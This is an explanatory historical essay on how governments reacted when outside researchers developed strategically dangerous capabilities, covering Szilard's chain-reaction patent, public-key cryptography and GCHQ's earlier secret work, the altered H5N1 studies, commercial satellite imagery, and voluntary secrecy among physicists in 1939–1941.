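# How Governments Respond When Private Researchers Gain Strategically Dangerous Capabilities

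## The discoveries and the people who made them

Governments keep weapons laboratories and codebreaking agencies partly to be the first to know anything that could decide a war. Several times since the 1930s, people outside government have developed such knowledge or technology first, or soon after the government did. Officials then had to decide what to do about scientists and companies who held no security clearance, had broken no law and mostly wanted to publish or sell what they had. Such knowledge or technology counts as a *strategically dangerous capability* when officials believe it could shift military or intelligence advantage, or cause mass harm, if others had it. The main historical examples are the nuclear chain reaction in the 1930s, public-key cryptography in the 1970s, high-resolution satellite photographs on open sale from 1999, and a bird flu virus that two laboratories altered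 in work that became public in 2011. The most capable AI models became another example in 2026. Governments have responded with anything from a quiet request to a full takeover, and their options depended a good deal on what the capability was and who already had it.

### The nuclear chain reaction

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, had left Berlin soon after Hitler took power. In London in September 1933, he read a newspaper report of a speech in which Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, dismissed talk of industrial atomic energy as moonshine. As Szilard told it in *Reminiscences* (1968), he was thinking about this on a walk, stopped for a red light on Southampton Row, and realized as he crossed how a nuclear reaction might sustain itself. A neutron carries no electric charge, so the nucleus of an atom doesn't repel it. If the nucleus of some element split when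 it absorbed one neutron and gave off two, those two could split two more nuclei, and a large enough lump of the element would keep the process going.

Szilard knew of no such element, and five years passed before anyone did. In December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found barium, a much lighter element, in uranium that they had bombarded with neutrons. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch then worked out that the uranium nucleus had split, as Energy Encyclopedia's *Fission Chain Reaction* recounts. Szilard, by then in the United States, heard the news in January 1939 and realized at once that the fragments should release extra neutrons. On 3 March he and Walter Zinn found those neutrons in an afternoon at Columbia University. Enrico Fermi, working in the same building, and a French team under Frédéric Joliot-Curie confirmed the effect that month. According to the US Department of Energy's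 *Leo Szilard*, the experiments showed that uranium released about two neutrons for each one it absorbed.

A chain reaction can explode if two of the neutrons released by each fission split another nucleus. Starting from one fission, the number per generation doubles to 2, 4 and 8, reaching 1,024 after ten doublings and 2⁸⁰, or about 1.2 × 10²⁴, after 80. All the generations together add up to roughly 2.4 × 10²⁴ fissions, enough to use up nearly a kilogram of uranium-235, the form of uranium used in bombs, which contains about 2.6 × 10²⁴ atoms per kilogram.

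Atomic Archive's *Time of Reaction* estimates that a neutron crosses a baseball-sized lump of uranium in about a hundred-millionth of a second, and that 80 generations take just under a millionth of a second. *Explosive chain reaction*, from the International Panel on Fissile Materials, a group of arms-control experts, puts the energy from splitting a kilogram of uranium at the equivalent of 18,000 tons of TNT. About half of that energy is released in the last generation, which is as large as all the earlier ones together. In practice, some neutrons escape through the surface or are absorbed by nuclei that do not split, so the chain reaction dies out in a small lump. The critical mass is the amount of uranium at which the chain reaction just sustains itself.

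Physicists were the first to become alarmed. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt that Szilard had helped to draft. It warned that a single bomb of the new type, carried by boat into a port, "might very well destroy the whole port" and some of the land around it (Carnegie Endowment, 2005). It added that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had seized. Szilard had already asked the US Army and Navy for research money that year, and both had refused. The letter to Roosevelt presented the research as a race that Germany might already have started.

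### Public-key cryptography

Until the mid-1970s, as far as anyone in the open literature knew, two people who wanted to write to each other in cipher first had to share a secret key, sent by courier or registered mail. In *New Directions in Cryptography*, Diffie and Hellman (1976) explained why this would not work for computer networks. A network of *n* users contains (*n*² − *n*)/2 possible pairs, so a thousand users would need 499,500 separate keys, and a business could not reasonably wait for a courier before sending its first message to a new customer.

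Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, both at Stanford University, proposed splitting the key in two. The owner publishes the half that locks messages in a public directory and keeps the half that unlocks them secret. The scheme is safe as long as working out the secret half from the public one would take an impossible amount of computing. A 2026 lecture at MIT credits the idea to Ralph Merkle and, independently, to Diffie and Hellman.

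The 1976 paper had a way for two strangers to agree on a shared key over an open line, but no complete cipher of the new kind. Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology supplied one in April 1977, and it took the name RSA from their initials. ThatsMaths' *A Toy Example of RSA Encryption* (2016) runs it with numbers small enough for a pocket calculator:

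1. The recipient picks two prime numbers, 5 and 11, and multiplies them to get 55. She also works out (5 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 40.
2. She picks 7, which shares no factor with 40, and then looks for a partner that gives a remainder of 1 when she multiplies it by 7 and divides by 40. The number 23 will do, since 7 × 23 = 161 = 4 × 40 + 1.
3. She publishes 55 and 7. She keeps 23 to herself.
4. A correspondent wants to send the letter H, the eighth in the alphabet. He raises 8 to the 7th power, which is 2,097,152, divides by 55 and sends the remainder, 2.
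5. She raises 2 to the 23rd power, which is 8,388,608, divides by 55 and gets a remainder of 8. That is H again.

The trick works because raising a number to the 7th power and then to the 23rd is the same as raising it to the 161st, and the remainders after dividing by 55 repeat every 40 powers. So the 161st power leaves the same remainder as the first, which is the message itself.

An eavesdropper sees 55, 7 and 2. To find 23 he needs the 40, and to get the 40 he needs the two primes that multiply to 55. Anyone can factor 55, so in *A Method for Obtaining Digital Signatures and Public-Key Cryptosystems*, Rivest, Shamir and Adleman recommended a number of about 200 digits. They estimated that the fastest factoring method they knew, at a million steps a second, would need 3.8 billion years to factor it. They acknowledged that nobody had proved factoring to be hard, though mathematicians had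 been working on it for three hundred years.

The US National Security Agency (NSA) gathers intelligence partly by reading other governments' messages, which it can do when those governments use poor ciphers or handle their keys badly. The published method offered a strong cipher that didn't need couriers to deliver keys. Bobby Ray Inman, who became the agency's director in the summer of 1977, recalled in Stanford Magazine's *Keeping Secrets* (2014) the worry that foreign countries would adopt cryptography that made their traffic "exceedingly hard to decrypt and read". Robert Kibler, an NSA mathematician, described a broader concern in an internal journal in 1979. He thought the most certain harm would come from the outside world's growing knowledge, which would erode a technical lead based on ideas only the agencies knew.

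### The same discovery, in secret

*The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, an insider's account by James Ellis, describes how he and two colleagues at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, found the same methods before the academics did. In the 1960s the armed forces were struggling to manage the vast quantity of key material that secure communication needed. Ellis assumed, like everyone else, that there was no way round it. Then he came across a wartime Bell Telephone report that described a way to protect a phone call without exchanging a key. The recipient adds noise to the line and, because he knows what he added, can subtract it at his own end, while an interceptor hears only noise.

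Ellis saw that the scrambling worked because the recipient took part in it, and asked whether written messages could be protected the same way. The question came to him in bed one night, and he proved in a few minutes that it was possible. GCHQ circulated the proof internally in January 1970 under the name "non-secret encryption". A usable version took longer, because Ellis's number theory was weak. In November 1973 Clifford Cocks found one that is essentially RSA. The public exponent in his scheme is always equal to the modulus, while RSA lets the user choose it. In January 1974 Malcolm Williamson wrote up a second method, and later a simpler one that matches the Diffie–Hellman key exchange almost exactly.

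British secrecy therefore preserved a lead of about six years on the idea and less than three and a half on the working cipher. Even Ellis, who was best placed to judge, could not easily tell how close the outside researchers were. Bomgardner's *Non-Secret Encryption*, a history from the NSA's cryptologic history centre, reports that Ellis wrote in July 1976 that Diffie and Hellman had the abstract concept but little notion of how to make it practical. An NSA official filed a damage assessment in October, with the subject line "Non-Secret Encryption: A Non-Secret", and Diffie and Hellman's key exchange was in print by November.

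GCHQ made its claim of priority public only in December 1997, a month after Ellis died. A claim made twenty years late by a secret agency invites some doubt, but Diffie accepted it, according to Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers*, and GCHQ has since released Ellis's 1970 papers. Merkle and Hellman published another family of public-key schemes, based on a puzzle about packing a knapsack. Ellis conceded that the closed community had not anticipated these schemes, though they turned out to be weak.

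### Bird flu that might spread between people

H5N1 is a bird influenza virus that occasionally infects people who work closely with birds. By the spring of 2012, the World Health Organization had received reports of 602 human cases, about 60% of them fatal, according to Tu's *Between Publishing and Perishing?*. The true death rate could be lower, because milder infections may have gone unrecorded. The virus had not caused a pandemic because it hardly ever passed from one person to another. Nobody knew why, or how much it would have to change before it could spread easily between people.

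Virologists Ron Fouchier, at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka, at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, separately studied H5N1 in ferrets, which flu researchers commonly use as stand-ins for people. Both found that certain genetic changes could let the virus spread easily between mammals, and so perhaps between people. They wanted to learn whether such changes were possible so that health agencies could watch for them in wild viruses and start on vaccines early. They argued that dangerous flu strains can appear without warning, and that not knowing about this one was itself dangerous.

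The officials and scientists who objected feared that an altered virus might escape from a laboratory, or that somebody might use the published results to make one. If a virus ever combined easy spread with a death rate close to that of the reported cases, the result would be a global catastrophe. Such research is hard to regulate because a health agency needs the same findings that a bioterrorist would want. Ciphers present a similar problem, since they protect banks and hostile embassies equally well, but at worst a cipher could leave the NSA unable to read messages.

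### Satellite pictures for sale

Commercial satellite imagery has no single discoverer. The United States and the Soviet Union had photographed each other from orbit for years, and China joined them in 1970. Commercial satellites made such pictures available to paying customers. Richelson (2012), in *Commercial Satellite Imagery and National Security*, traces the steps. In 1972 the United States launched the first satellite of the civilian Landsat series, and for security reasons it limited such satellites to a resolution no finer than 33 feet (10 metres). France's SPOT satellite reached that resolution in 1986, slightly better than that of the earliest American spy satellites. In September 1999 a Colorado company, Space Imaging, launched IKONOS, which had a resolution of 2.7 feet (about 80 centimetres). A later American satellite, WorldView-2, had a resolution of 18 inches, and by 2012 the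 industry was developing one with a resolution of 13 inches (33 centimetres).

Resolution is roughly the width of ground that one pixel covers. An object smaller than a pixel does not show up separately, and an object must span a fair number of pixels before its shape is recognizable. The table gives the approximate length and width, in pixels, of some objects of typical size.

| Object | At 10 metres | At 1 metre | At 30 centimetres |
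|---|---|---|---|
| Runway, 3,000 m by 45 m | 300 by 4 or 5 | 3,000 by 45 | 10,000 by 150 |
| Fighter aircraft, 15 m by 10 m | 1 or 2 by 1 | 15 by 10 | 50 by 33 |
| Car, 4.5 m by 1.8 m | less than one | 4 or 5 by 2 | 15 by 6 |

At a resolution of 10 metres, a buyer can recognise an airfield but cannot tell whether there are planes on it. Such images were still useful. The Pentagon used SPOT pictures of Soviet naval bases and airfields in its public reports, and outside analysts found launch sites for Chinese-made missiles in Saudi Arabia. At 1 metre, an aircraft's wings are visible and a car is a small smudge, so an analyst can count both. At 30 centimetres, vehicle outlines are clear enough for an analyst to begin telling one type from another.

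Concern about satellite images began well before the images were any good. In 1973 the CIA looked into an order for Landsat images, apparently placed on China's behalf, and concluded that China could use them in targeting missiles. Later the concern was that images could reveal troop movements. In February 1991 General Norman Schwarzkopf sent a large force on a wide sweep around the Iraqi army before driving it out of Kuwait. Officials and military writers could imagine the maneuver failing if Iraq had been able to buy a satellite image of the troops on their way.

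### Did anyone stumble?

Researchers mostly made discoveries like these by looking for them, though people often describe them as accidents. Szilard spent five years looking for a chain reaction. He tried to interest colleagues in beryllium, then decided that somebody should test all 92 known elements in turn, and asked the chemist and Zionist leader Chaim Weizmann for £2,000 to pay for it. Weizmann could not raise the money. In 1938 Szilard tested indium and found nothing. On 21 December he wrote to the British Admiralty to withdraw the patent on the idea, which he had assigned to it to keep it secret. Within weeks he had heard about fission and cancelled the letter. For the experiment at Columbia he borrowed $2,000 from an inventor friend and rented a gram of radium.

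Szilard had not, however, invented a bomb in 1934. The historian Alex Wellerstein went through his patent line by line on the Nuclear Secrecy Blog and found it muddled. Its main example is a chain that alternates between carbon and beryllium and relies on a double neutron nobody had observed. Each reaction sets off only one more, so the reactions do not multiply and there is no explosion. The patent does suggest that some elements might give off several neutrons at once, but Szilard had no evidence that any did. Wellerstein concludes that a sensible reader in 1934 could have put the patent aside, and that Szilard's real advantage was having done so much of the thinking by the time Hahn and Strassmann supplied the missing piece, fission. That seems right. If anyone missed something in 1934, it was Fermi, who bombarded uranium with neutrons and did not recognise what he was seeing.

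The other discoveries weren't accidents either. Diffie and Hellman set out to solve the key-distribution problem, and acknowledged a grant from the National Science Foundation, a US government agency. The same foundation and the Office of Naval Research funded the RSA work, so the Navy helped pay for a cipher that the NSA would come to regret. The US National Institutes of Health funded the flu studies. Space Imaging could launch IKONOS because a US presidential directive of March 1994 had opened the way for licensed high-resolution satellites. The only real accident is peripheral to the flu story. Tu mentions Australian researchers who in 2001 unintentionally made a strain of mousepox that killed even vaccinated mice.

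Only Szilard fits the picture of a lone outsider who surprises the state, and he spent months trying to get its attention. In the other cases, a public body had funded the work, licensed it, or, in GCHQ's case, already held the result in secret. Officials had chances to think about these capabilities before they were finished, but they tended to misjudge how far the work would go and how soon.

### Timeline and legal terms

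Szilard conceived the chain reaction in 1933 and filed for a patent in 1934. Hahn and Strassmann discovered fission in December 1938, the Columbia and French teams detected the extra neutrons in March 1939, and Fermi's group in Chicago ran the first self-sustaining reaction on 2 December 1942. Ellis proved in 1970 that public-key encryption was possible, and Cocks and Williamson made it practical in 1973 and 1974. Diffie and Hellman published the idea in 1976, RSA followed in 1977, and GCHQ acknowledged its earlier work in 1997. The first Landsat flew in 1972, SPOT in 1986 and IKONOS in 1999, five years after the directive that allowed it. The dispute over the Fouchier and Kawaoka papers became public in December 2011, and *Nature* published Kawaoka's in May 2012.

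*Classification* is a government's decision to mark information as secret because its release would damage national security. Only people with clearance may then see it. In the United States, classification rests mainly on an executive order, with a separate statute, the Atomic Energy Act, for nuclear matters. It mostly binds people who have agreed to keep such information secret, such as officials and contractors. According to an internal history quoted by Stanford Magazine, the NSA regarded the Diffie–Hellman technique as classified, though it admitted that Diffie and Hellman had never seen classified material. Stanford's lawyer concluded in 1977 that neither the order nor the Act stopped Hellman from publishing.

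*Prior restraint* is a government order that forbids speech or publication in advance rather than punishing it afterwards. US courts presume that such orders violate the First Amendment, which protects free speech, unless the government can justify them. A rule requiring scientists to get permission before publishing can also count as prior restraint.

*Export control* is a requirement to get a government licence before providing listed goods, software or technical information to foreigners. Tu explains that under Dutch law, passing controlled knowledge to a foreign national without a licence is a violation even if no physical object leaves the Netherlands.

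## Noticing that an outsider has something dangerous

Officials cannot classify, restrain or license a capability until they know it exists. In most of these cases, the researchers told them about it or published their work. The hard part was judging whether the capability was real, and the person who had to decide was often a soldier or an administrator who knew little of the science.

### Szilard's patent

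Szilard began filing British patent applications on 12 March 1934. He had read H. G. Wells's *The World Set Free*, a novel in which atomic bombs destroy the world's major cities, and he did not want anyone to publish the chain reaction. As Szilard later explained, an inventor in Britain could keep a patent secret only by assigning it to the government, so he tried to do that.

The War Office, which ran the army, did not want Szilard's specification. On 27 September 1935 Szilard explained his ideas to the Director of Radiological Research at the army's Research Department in Woolwich. Eleven days later Coombes (1935), the Director of Artillery, confirmed an earlier refusal, writing that there appeared to be "no reason to keep the specification secret" as far as the War Department was concerned. The army had therefore considered the idea at least twice, the second time after hearing from Szilard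 himself.

The Admiralty, which ran the navy, accepted Szilard's patent as a gift in February 1936, according to the Nuclear Weapon Archive. The Patent Office approved the patent in late March and withheld it from publication. In December 1938 Szilard asked to withdraw the patent. He cancelled the request five weeks later, by telegram on 26 January 1939 and again by letter a week after that.

Szilard was right that neutrons could carry a chain reaction, and that the reaction would grow if each neutron released more than one new neutron, but he was wrong about almost everything a reader would have needed to know to produce one. Wellerstein's account on the Nuclear Secrecy Blog shows that the text got worse as Szilard revised it. The application of March 1934 had a passage about chains of ordinary neutrons in an unstable element, with uranium and thorium as examples. Szilard removed that passage,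 and in the final version, of April 1935, he insisted that two kinds of neutron had to take part, one of them a heavier kind whose existence nobody had established.

The reactions in Szilard's patent were also poor sources of energy, though he described how their heat might drive a turbine. Wellerstein calculates that one round of the carbon and beryllium chain would release about 3.3 million electronvolts, roughly a hundredth of the energy of one fission. The patent's only example of a reaction that could multiply, in which beryllium absorbs one neutron and emits two, would use up energy.

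Some of this was bad luck. Beryllium had looked promising because physicists were relying on a wrong published figure for the mass of helium, which Hans Bethe later corrected. A reader of Wellerstein's blog objected that double neutrons were not a crank's idea, since Rutherford had proposed them in 1920. Wellerstein replied that patenting a process that needs a particle goes well beyond speculating that the particle exists. That seems fair, and an artillery officer in 1935 had little else by which to judge the patent. Other physicists weren't encouraging either. Patrick Blackett, later a Nobel laureate, had told Szilard that he would have no luck with "such fantastic ideas in England", though he might in Russia.

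Historians disagree about what Szilard wanted from the patent. He said he wanted secrecy. Wellerstein gave Katja Grace a different reason in *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*. A secret patent had to pass through military channels, where technical people would examine it and might decide to fund the research. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New report* (2015), which summarises a longer study Grace did for the institute, leaves the motive open and concludes that the patent neither kept nuclear technology secret nor brought it to the military's attention. Funding might not have changed much, since even Fermi had missed fission and Szilard was not an especially skilful experimenter.

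The Admiralty kept the patent secret for thirteen years, including the four after the United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan. In 1949 Szilard asked the British government about his patents, and Perrin (1949), an official in the atomic energy division of the Ministry of Supply, replied that he saw no reason for the secrecy. He checked with the US Atomic Energy Commission, which had no objection, and the patent appeared on 28 September. Perrin believed that it depended on isotopes for which there was still no evidence, and that it would not stand up in law. He was not neutral, because Szilard's agent was also suggesting that the government might buy the rights to a related patent. But Wellerstein, who had no such interest, also finds nothing of practical use in the text.

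### The same news in several capitals

On 18 March 1939 Joliot-Curie's team published its neutron results in *Nature* and pointed out that a chain reaction might follow. Several governments therefore had the chance to learn of this possibility at almost the same time. MIRI credits the publication with setting off nuclear weapons programmes in several countries. How quickly each government acted depended a good deal on who brought it the news and which official received it.

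In Germany, the chemist Paul Harteck and his assistant Wilhelm Groth wrote to the army in April that the new physics would probably make possible an explosive many orders of magnitude more powerful than existing ones, and that the first country to use it would have an insurmountable lead. Their letter reached Kurt Diebner, a nuclear physicist stuck in the ordnance department studying ordinary explosives. Diebner took it to Hans Geiger, one of the country's senior physicists, who recommended going ahead, and the army agreed. A separate warning to the education ministry led to a meeting of physicists in Berlin on 29 April.

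The French team won the support of Raoul Dautry, who became armaments minister after war broke out in September. Early in 1940 Dautry sent an agent to Norway for heavy water, which the team wanted for slowing neutrons, and the agent brought back nearly all there was.

In the United States, Wigner telephoned Charles Edison, the assistant secretary of the navy, to say that Fermi would be in Washington the next day. Fermi described the possibilities to a navy committee with his usual caution, and nothing came of it. Afterwards Ross Gunn, a navy adviser who had attended, telephoned a colleague to ask who Fermi was and whether he was a Fascist. In July Szilard asked Gunn for money. Gunn answered that the navy had almost no way to support such research but would like to hear of any results.

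Like the German army, the U.S. Navy had a physicist, Gunn, and Wellerstein notes that the Naval Research Laboratory was already looking into fission. The navy had noticed the issue but had no easy way to pay outsiders for an experiment that might lead nowhere. Germany started quickly, but MIRI finds that its project ended up far behind the American one for a number of unrelated reasons.

### Einstein's letter and the first $6,000

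Einstein's letter to Roosevelt was dated 2 August 1939. Alexander Sachs, an economist with contacts in the White House, had offered to deliver it in person, and did so on 11 October, according to the Department of Energy. Szilard's covering letter to Sachs was dated 15 August, so Sachs had held Einstein's letter for about eight weeks. Roosevelt then appointed a committee, which met only ten days after the delivery. Lyman Briggs, director of the National Bureau of Standards, chaired it, and the army and navy each sent an ordnance officer. According to *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the US government's official account, it was the only uranium committee with official status until June 1940.

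Szilard had gone to the first meeting hoping for the government's endorsement, which he thought would help him raise private money. When the army's representative, Colonel Adamson, asked how much he needed, Szilard said about $2,000 for graphite, or perhaps $6,000 including the experiments that would follow. Adamson told the physicists that it usually took two wars to find out whether a new weapon was any good, and that morale won wars anyway. Wigner answered politely that in that case the army might manage with a smaller budget, and Adamson said they could have their $2,000.

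The committee eventually promised $6,000, and the money arrived in the spring of 1940. Szilard later called it incredible that between the end of June 1939 and that spring nobody in the United States had run any experiments on a chain reaction in natural uranium.

Officials were also uneasy about the people who had brought them the news. Briggs at first wanted to leave Szilard and Fermi out of the committee's April 1940 meeting because the subject was secret, even though they had produced the figures. In June he dissolved a technical group that included them right after it met. He explained that if the project failed, Congress might ask why the government had spent so much on the advice of people who were not long-standing citizens. According to Szilard, dissolving the group halted American work on uranium for six months.

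Popular histories often treat the letter as the start of the Manhattan Project. Wellerstein told Grace that he doubts it made much difference, because some part of the government would soon have set up a similar committee. He thinks the turning point was a 1941 British report, which concluded that the United States could build a bomb without great difficulty. The chairman of the American committee did not pass the report on. A British emissary eventually travelled to the United States to find out what had happened to it, and persuaded more senior scientists himself.

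### When the government was already involved

The NSA already understood ciphers, and it had known about the Stanford work for months when Diffie and Hellman's paper came out in November 1976. It also knew Hellman, a leading critic of a new federal encryption standard that the agency had helped to shape. According to *American Cryptology during the Cold War, 1945-1989* (Johnson, 1998), an internal NSA history, two agency officials, David Boak and Cecil Corry, visited John Pasta, who ran mathematical and computer research at the National Science Foundation, in April 1977. The foundation already let the NSA comment on the technical merits of some grant proposals, but Pasta thought academic freedom was at stake and refused to give the agency any control over future grants.

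The agency had anticipated the research but had no authority over it, and was unsure whether to do anything. After Inman became director that summer, he assigned two groups to study the question. G Group, one of the agency's codebreaking divisions, argued for doing nothing because any public discussion would make foreign governments think harder about their ciphers and perhaps buy better ones. It was most worried about Third World countries.

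US health officials had paid for the bird flu research but reacted only after it was finished. Fouchier described his altered virus at a conference in Malta in September 2011. That autumn the officials sent his manuscript and Kawaoka's to a biosecurity advisory board, and in December the government asked both teams to leave details out of their papers.

Officials had the least to discover in the case of satellites. A company needed a government licence to launch one, and the US government had settled its policy on high-resolution images more than five years before IKONOS was launched.

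### How long it took

Time in the table runs from when the result became public, except for Szilard's idea, where it runs from the day he had it. The first official act means the first one that had some effect, which excludes Fermi's wasted trip to the navy.

| Capability | Starting point | First official act | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Szilard's chain reaction | Idea, September 1933 | Admiralty accepts the patent, February 1936 | 29 |
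| Uranium chain reaction, Germany | French paper, March 1939 | Berlin meeting, April 1939 | 1 to 2 |
| Uranium chain reaction, France | French paper, March 1939 | Armaments ministry supports the team, after September 1939 | 6 or more |
| Uranium chain reaction, United States | French paper, March 1939 | Uranium committee meets, October 1939 | 7 |
| Public-key cryptography | Paper, November 1976 | NSA visits the science foundation, April 1977 | 5 |
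| Altered bird flu | Conference talk, September 2011 | Advisory board review, autumn 2011 | 3 at most |
| High-resolution satellite images | IKONOS launch, September 1999 | Presidential directive, March 1994 | 66 before launch |

These numbers depend too much on the choice of dates to show a trend. Szilard's 29 months, for instance, fall to about 20 if the count starts in June 1934, when he filed the application that became the secret patent. A first act could also be very small. The American committee of October 1939 took about six more months to provide any money.

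### Two ways to misjudge

Officials can dismiss a real capability or make too much of a minor one. The American response in 1939 is a better example of the first mistake than the War Office's letter of 1935, which was written before there was any capability to dismiss. When the Americans responded, physicists in New York and Paris had already detected the neutrons released by fission, and the officials in charge still treated the matter as a curiosity.

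Others were sceptical too. The research director of Union Carbon and Carbide, a chemicals firm, would not lend Szilard $2,000 worth of graphite. Fermi had first responded to the danger of a bomb with "Nuts!", meaning that the chance of a chain reaction was remote, perhaps 10 per cent. Isidor Rabi, a colleague at Columbia, objected that 10 per cent is not remote if we may die of it. Szilard thought that he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative, but that Fermi took this to mean playing the possibility down, while he himself took it to mean assuming the worst and taking precautions.

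Szilard's rule makes sense when precautions take little effort and do little harm. The Admiralty overrated his patent, but keeping it secret took almost no effort and deprived nobody of anything useful. Overreacting can do more harm when it attracts attention. In July 1977 an NSA employee, Joseph Meyer, wrote on his own initiative to warn a professional society that its members might need government approval to publish on cryptography. A journalist at *Science* traced Meyer to the agency, and the Senate decided to hold hearings. Meyer's letter had drawn public attention to the research that worried the NSA, which was roughly the danger G Group later described.

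Officials in 1939 could have cheaply funded a measurement that would go a long way towards showing whether a chain reaction was practical. Szilard wanted graphite to measure how many neutrons the material absorbed. Fermi made the measurement in the spring of 1940, after the government's money came through. George Pegram, the head of Fermi's department at Columbia, then decided that the university should not publish the result.

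## Asking researchers to keep quiet

Pegram kept Fermi's graphite measurement out of print in 1940, although no law required it and no official had asked him to. Szilard had been trying to arrange this kind of voluntary secrecy since 1935, when he suggested to the head of physics at Oxford that results from dangerous research be shared only with nuclear physicists in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries. According to Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976), British physicists were unenthusiastic because they thought his chain reaction unworkable, suspected from his patents that he was after money, and disliked secrecy in science on principle.

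### Szilard's campaign of 1939

Szilard tried again once fission was known. On 2 February 1939 he wrote to Joliot-Curie in Paris that fission might release neutrons, that this could lead to extremely dangerous bombs, and that some physicists in New York were wondering whether to keep their results out of print. He said he would cable if they agreed on anything. Fermi wrote to Paris two days later and mentioned his work on fission, but not secrecy. After weeks without a cable, Joliot-Curie and his colleagues Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski assumed that Szilard had dropped the idea, and in March they published their discovery that fission releases neutrons.

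The Columbia physicists had found the same thing and sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops marched into what was left of Czechoslovakia. A few days later Szilard and Edward Teller, another Hungarian refugee, pressed Fermi to hold the papers back. Fermi thought publication was basic to scientific morality, but he went along with the majority and asked the journal to delay publication.

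Then the French paper reached New York, and Fermi thought there was no secret left to keep. Szilard answered that nobody had yet published the number of neutrons released per fission, which determined whether a chain reaction could grow. He also thought that Joliot-Curie would have to agree to stop publishing if Columbia withheld its results, because Columbia would be reading French results while the French saw none of Columbia's. They left the decision to Pegram.

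While Pegram thought it over, Szilard and the Austrian physicist Victor Weisskopf drafted a telegram to Halban, who was a friend of Weisskopf's. They proposed that physicists keep sending papers to journals, to record who had found what and when, but that the journals delay printing them. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts privately. Blackett and another leading British physicist, John Cockcroft, quickly backed the plan, and a group at the Carnegie Institution in Washington promised to hold back its future papers. Niels Bohr, who was visiting from Copenhagen, doubted that anyone could keep important results from military experts, but he went along with it. Szilard's circle also brought in John Tate, who edited the *Physical Review* and saw nearly every important American physics paper before it appeared.

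The French team refused. Joliot-Curie believed in the international fellowship of scientists, and the team didn't expect everyone to keep to a pact that, as far as they knew, came from two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group. They needed to be first to raise money for nuclear power, which they thought was much closer than a bomb. They also doubted that private manuscripts would stay out of Germany and the Soviet Union. They first cabled that the proposal was reasonable but too late, because an American news service had reported that the Carnegie group had already found the important neutrons in February. In fact, the group had seen only a few late neutrons, which could not sustain a chain reaction. Szilard explained the error, but Joliot-Curie replied that he would publish.

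According to Weart, only Columbia was doing a similar experiment when the French made their March discovery, though the French thought laboratories everywhere were racing them. An agreement between the two laboratories might have kept that result quiet for a while, but neither knew that they were the only two, and Fermi's letter had only confirmed to the French that they had a competitor.

Pegram decided that secrecy was hopeless, and Columbia released its papers. On 22 April *Nature* printed a second French paper, which estimated that each fission released between three and four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5, so the paper made a chain reaction look easier than it was. MIRI credits the March paper with starting several national programmes, but Weart gives more weight to the April paper because it persuaded many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. The April paper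 prompted George Thomson to warn the British government and led to the letters to the German army and education ministry. The Berlin meeting took place a week after it appeared.

### Breit's committee

Scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission after war broke out in September 1939, but the Americans kept publishing. Szilard hoped that the Briggs committee would act. He suggested paying a supplement to young physicists who held back work, since those who had not yet made a name would be giving up more than Fermi would. The committee did not adopt the suggestion. In April 1940 Admiral Harold Bowen, observing one of its meetings, suggested that the scientists censor themselves as they thought necessary.

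Szilard had already asked the *Physical Review* in February to delay a long paper in which he calculated how a reactor would behave and concluded that one could probably work. He then persuaded Herbert Anderson, a graduate student of Fermi's, to hold back a doctoral thesis that was already in proof. In late May Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper pointing out that uranium-238, the common form of uranium, would turn into a new element inside a reactor, and that this element, now called plutonium, should undergo fission. Turner had described the easiest route to a bomb without realising it. Szilard told him that the reactor paper was secret, hinting at an official policy that did not exist, and Turner asked the journal to delay his own paper.

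Persuading authors one at a time let some papers through. In June the *Physical Review* printed a letter in which Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson of Berkeley reported making neptunium from uranium, the first step in Turner's chain. They hadn't seen any connection with fission. Physicists as far away as Britain protested.

By then Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, had found a better method. He had recently joined a division of the National Research Council, part of the National Academy of Sciences, and persuaded it to set up a committee on publications, with himself in charge of papers on uranium. On his own initiative he asked journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them. His committee passed the papers round by post, released the harmless ones and sent the rest to a limited number of researchers. Breit told the editors that he expected to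 publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit.

Editors agreed, and within a few weeks Breit controlled what American physicists published on fission. While German troops were pursuing what was left of the French army, Ernest Lawrence, who ran the Berkeley laboratory, wrote that he would have opposed the idea six months earlier, but that "we are in many respects essentially on a war basis".

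The promise about credit was kept. According to APS News (2024), Tate eventually offered the president of the American Physical Society a last chance to stop publication of 18 letters and articles on nuclear physics. Glenn Seaborg, McMillan and two colleagues had submitted one of them, a report of what turned out to be plutonium, in January 1941. It was published in 1946.

Wellerstein told Grace that this was the first serious system for reviewing physics papers on security grounds, and that it gradually turned into the secrecy of the Manhattan Project. Civilian agencies took control of it first, then the army. The people who set it up expected it to be temporary.

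### Did the missing graphite figure mislead Germany?

A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. The main candidates in 1940 were heavy water, which was very scarce, and graphite, a form of carbon. Physicists express the chance that an atom will absorb a passing neutron as an area, as if the atom were a target. The figure Pegram withheld was the one Anderson and Fermi gave for carbon in April 1940, 3.0 millibarns (a millibarn is 10⁻²⁷ square centimetres).

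In January 1941 Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen in Heidelberg made a similar measurement. They let neutrons spread through a sphere of graphite bricks from Siemens and found the diffusion length *L*, a measure of how far neutrons get before something absorbs them. If *N* is the number of atoms per cubic centimetre and σₛ is the target area for scattering, meaning collisions in which the neutron bounces off, then the target area for absorption is

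σₐ = 1 / (3*N*²σₛ*L*²).

They measured *L* at 36 centimetres, which implied an absorption of 9.2 millibarns. They burned some of the graphite, found that impurities in the ash accounted for about 1.7 millibarns, and attributed the remaining 7.5 to the carbon itself. Another German physicist had calculated that a reactor could tolerate 7.8 at most. Bothe concluded that graphite was unsuitable, and the German programme focused on heavy water. *Piles of piles* (2020), a comparison of wartime reactor projects, gives the correct length as about 50 centimetres. Absorption varies with the inverse square of *L*, so this error made graphite appear about twice as absorbent as it is.

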